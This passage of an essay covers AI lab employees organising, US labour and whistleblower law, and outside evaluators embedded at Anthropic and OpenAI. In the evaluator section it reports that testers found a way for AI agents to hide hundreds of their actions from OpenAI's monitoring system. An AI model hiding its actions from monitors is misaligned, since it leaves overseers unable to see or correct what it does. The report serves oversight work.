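People organising on both sides of the dispute contacted Alexander, and in November 2026 he used his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to make the case for organising. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. Alexander vouches for its organisers and was recruiting for them, so he isn't a neutral judge of its prospects.

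He doesn't think staff need an official union, which would have to win a majority in a secret ballot. Two or more employees who act together already have some legal protection. He thinks top researchers hardly need it, because they are hard to replace and firing dozens of them for striking would make national news.

Alexander's most original idea is that staff at rival companies could make agreements their executives can't. For example, OpenAI's leaders might want to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they fear Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups promised to strike if their own company built one, neither company would need to fear that the other would race ahead. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build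 it, but he hopes the deal would give the industry a standard and governments a starting point.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows that staff of rival companies can agree on a text, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than going on strike. Each company's staff would also have to trust the other's to notice a secret project and walk out over it.

Alexander also suggests more modest demands that staff could make, such as figures on how the company divides its computing power, the data needed to measure how fast AI is speeding up AI research, or a deadline for giving outside evaluators employee-level access. He thinks staff who trust their leaders should organise too, because a promise is more credible when somebody inside can make a fuss if the company breaks it. Such an organisation might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when it didn't get the computing power it was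 promised.

Google's staff have had mixed success in opposing military work. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Columbia University law professor Kate Andrias says that staff campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and that Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google to refuse any classified military work. Google signed a deal anyway, as did OpenAI, Microsoft and several others. Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise, which Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, calls a first for a frontier AI company.

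These campaigns were mostly about military uses of AI, and others have been about working conditions. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. It may be harder to organise workers against making the product that the value of their shares depends on. Only 1.3% of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, and Andrias notes that many tech workers identify with management and its mission. A workers' organisation would also follow the majority of its members, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back.

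If Lovely and Alexander are right that researchers' leverage will soon fade, a new recruit who plans to organise has to win her colleagues' trust quickly.

### What US labour law protects

Alexander is right about the basic law. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In a 1962 case, seven machinists walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore and their employer fired them. They had no union, but the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them.

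It is harder to say which safety demands the law protects. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers are also protected when they pursue their interests as employees outside their own workplace, but not when a cause is too weakly connected to those interests. That test suggests roughly these answers for the demands Alexander has in mind, though a court might disagree.

| Demand | Would the law protect a walkout over it? |
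|---|---|
| No punishment for raising safety concerns | Very probably |
| A say in the automation of researchers' own jobs | Probably |
| More staff for the safety team | Probably, if the complaint is about members' own workload |
| Employee-level access for outside evaluators | Unclear |
| No AI designs that endanger the public | Probably not |

Alexander suggests starting with AI that improves itself, because it would automate researchers' jobs and so worry even colleagues who don't fear catastrophe. This works best for people who really are worried about their jobs, because if the organisers have written that jobs are a convenient way to raise safety concerns, the company's lawyers will find it.

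His essay also leaves out a large exception. The Act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and the courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Team leaders such as Hubinger and Marks may well fall into one of these groups, so the people whose threats would worry a company most could have the least protection.

Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Alexander imagines researchers jointly refusing to work on a looped transformer. If they kept working but refused that task, they would probably lose their protection, because the law generally doesn't let employees choose which parts of the job to do while drawing full pay. They would be safer walking out altogether over a protected demand.

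Alexander is slightly too pessimistic when he writes that a company can fill strikers' jobs during a strike and fire them afterwards. An employer can hire permanent replacements in an ordinary strike, but the strikers normally keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up. If the employer caused the strike by breaking labour law, it has to take the strikers back.

Deals between staff at different companies are riskier. Unions have some exemption from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) that a union loses it by joining with employers to control a market. Alexander admits that his looped-transformer deal might be on the edge of legality, particularly if Altman and Amodei had secretly encouraged it. He would still welcome a legal test, because he expects good publicity and weak penalties, but his readers at the companies would be the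 ones in court. In the Deccan Herald version of her essay, Andrias contrasts the United States with much of Western Europe, where workers can bargain across a whole industry.

### Whistleblower law

An employee who can't persuade enough colleagues may still be able to report a danger alone. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies warned in a public letter that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They wanted the companies to be more open to criticism. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried the signatories was legal.

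California partly dealt with this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The whistleblower section protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

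A tester who finds that a model helps people make nerve agents fits this description well. A pretraining engineer probably doesn't, but California's general labour code still protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. The special protection doesn't cover contractors, or disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. Jacob Coxon's warning that the whole industry was behaving recklessly would also have fit poorly, since he reported no wrongdoing and addressed the public.

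California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be receptive to reports from staff. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The federal law that Anthropic drafted could leave staff with fewer breaches to report, because it would stop states from requiring safety plans and incident reports.

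New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and protects reports to a supervisor or public body about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will place more legal duties on AI companies. Staff can then check whether their employer meets them.

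The EU applied its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use rules that European courts enforce. Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law, which protects some disclosures about dangers to health and safety.

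US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or a failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and it would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. It has no effect unless it becomes law, so anyone planning a disclosure should ask a lawyer for its current status.

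Anthropic's stock market listing may have given its staff another protection. Federal law covers staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic misled its investors about a safety problem, an employee who reported this could be protected even if her job had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's staff generally won't have this protection until their own company lists.

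Employees may need help exercising their legal rights. Alexander's contacts recommend Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice, including on how to resign effectively. Another option is Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that they readily suspect anyone who had complained internally about the same problem. Complaining internally first is often the responsible thing to do, but because it can draw suspicion later, an employee should probably talk to a lawyer before complaining to anyone.

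### Evaluators inside the companies

She may soon also be able to talk to outside evaluators at work. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that such evaluators were working inside their companies, but on very different terms.

OpenAI's first trial ran from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with some findings redacted.

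In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluation and that METR was the only organisation in the top tier. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

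OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms, and Apollo's are among the clearest.

| | OpenAI trial, July–August | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 2 | 6 | 6, for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data and records, and approved staff |
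| Publication | Broad summary | No prior approval needed | Two reports |
| What OpenAI or Anthropic can redact | Sensitive information | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluators discuss redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

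Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the November terms fall well short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. It also says that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

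OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the work. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but instead got one very large training run to study.

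Anthropic's terms are much better but have one important gap. The company encourages staff to share information with METR, except for some categories it considers likely to leak, including model architectures. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been arguing about architectures, trying to keep models' reasoning visible. If Anthropic planned a design that made reasoning equally hard to see, its employees might not be allowed to tell METR.

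### Closeness without equity

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so it doesn't seem short of money. Its staff can therefore study Anthropic closely without owning a share in it. Joe Benton and Josh Engels both left AI companies for METR, so at least some people with inside experience find it a good alternative.

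Other evaluators may have closer financial ties. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms offered outside testers funding or subsidised computing power, and payment did not depend on results. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

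METR still needs the companies' goodwill. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers. METR can't force a company to renew its access, and losing its place at Anthropic would be painful now that it has hired people to work there. The six may also come to like the people they work beside, though the experiments on bias don't show how much that would matter.

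The best evidence against this worry is how METR has behaved so far. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic report on automated AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access. But METR was criticising Anthropic's reasoning, which is easier for a company to tolerate than a public demand to cancel a release worth billions.

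Leaks could damage the arrangement faster than criticism could. AI companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information. OpenAI had suspected Ryan Greenblatt of leaking, which he denies, and METR later hired him. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR. The suspicion might have contributed to the tight limits on talking to staff, but those limits would also help a company protect its designs for commercial reasons.

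Organising could provoke a similar reaction. A company that expects its researchers to strike over a new design has a reason to tell fewer of them about it, or to hire people less likely to object. Managers who fear an organised staff might also restrict what employees can say to evaluators. Nobody has tested this with a strike over catastrophic risk at a leading AI company, but Korbak says former colleagues at OpenAI are already afraid to talk to outsiders.

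He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. A candidate could ask to see those rules before accepting an offer. If she needs approval to tell an evaluator what worries her, she will have less influence as an insider than her job title suggests.
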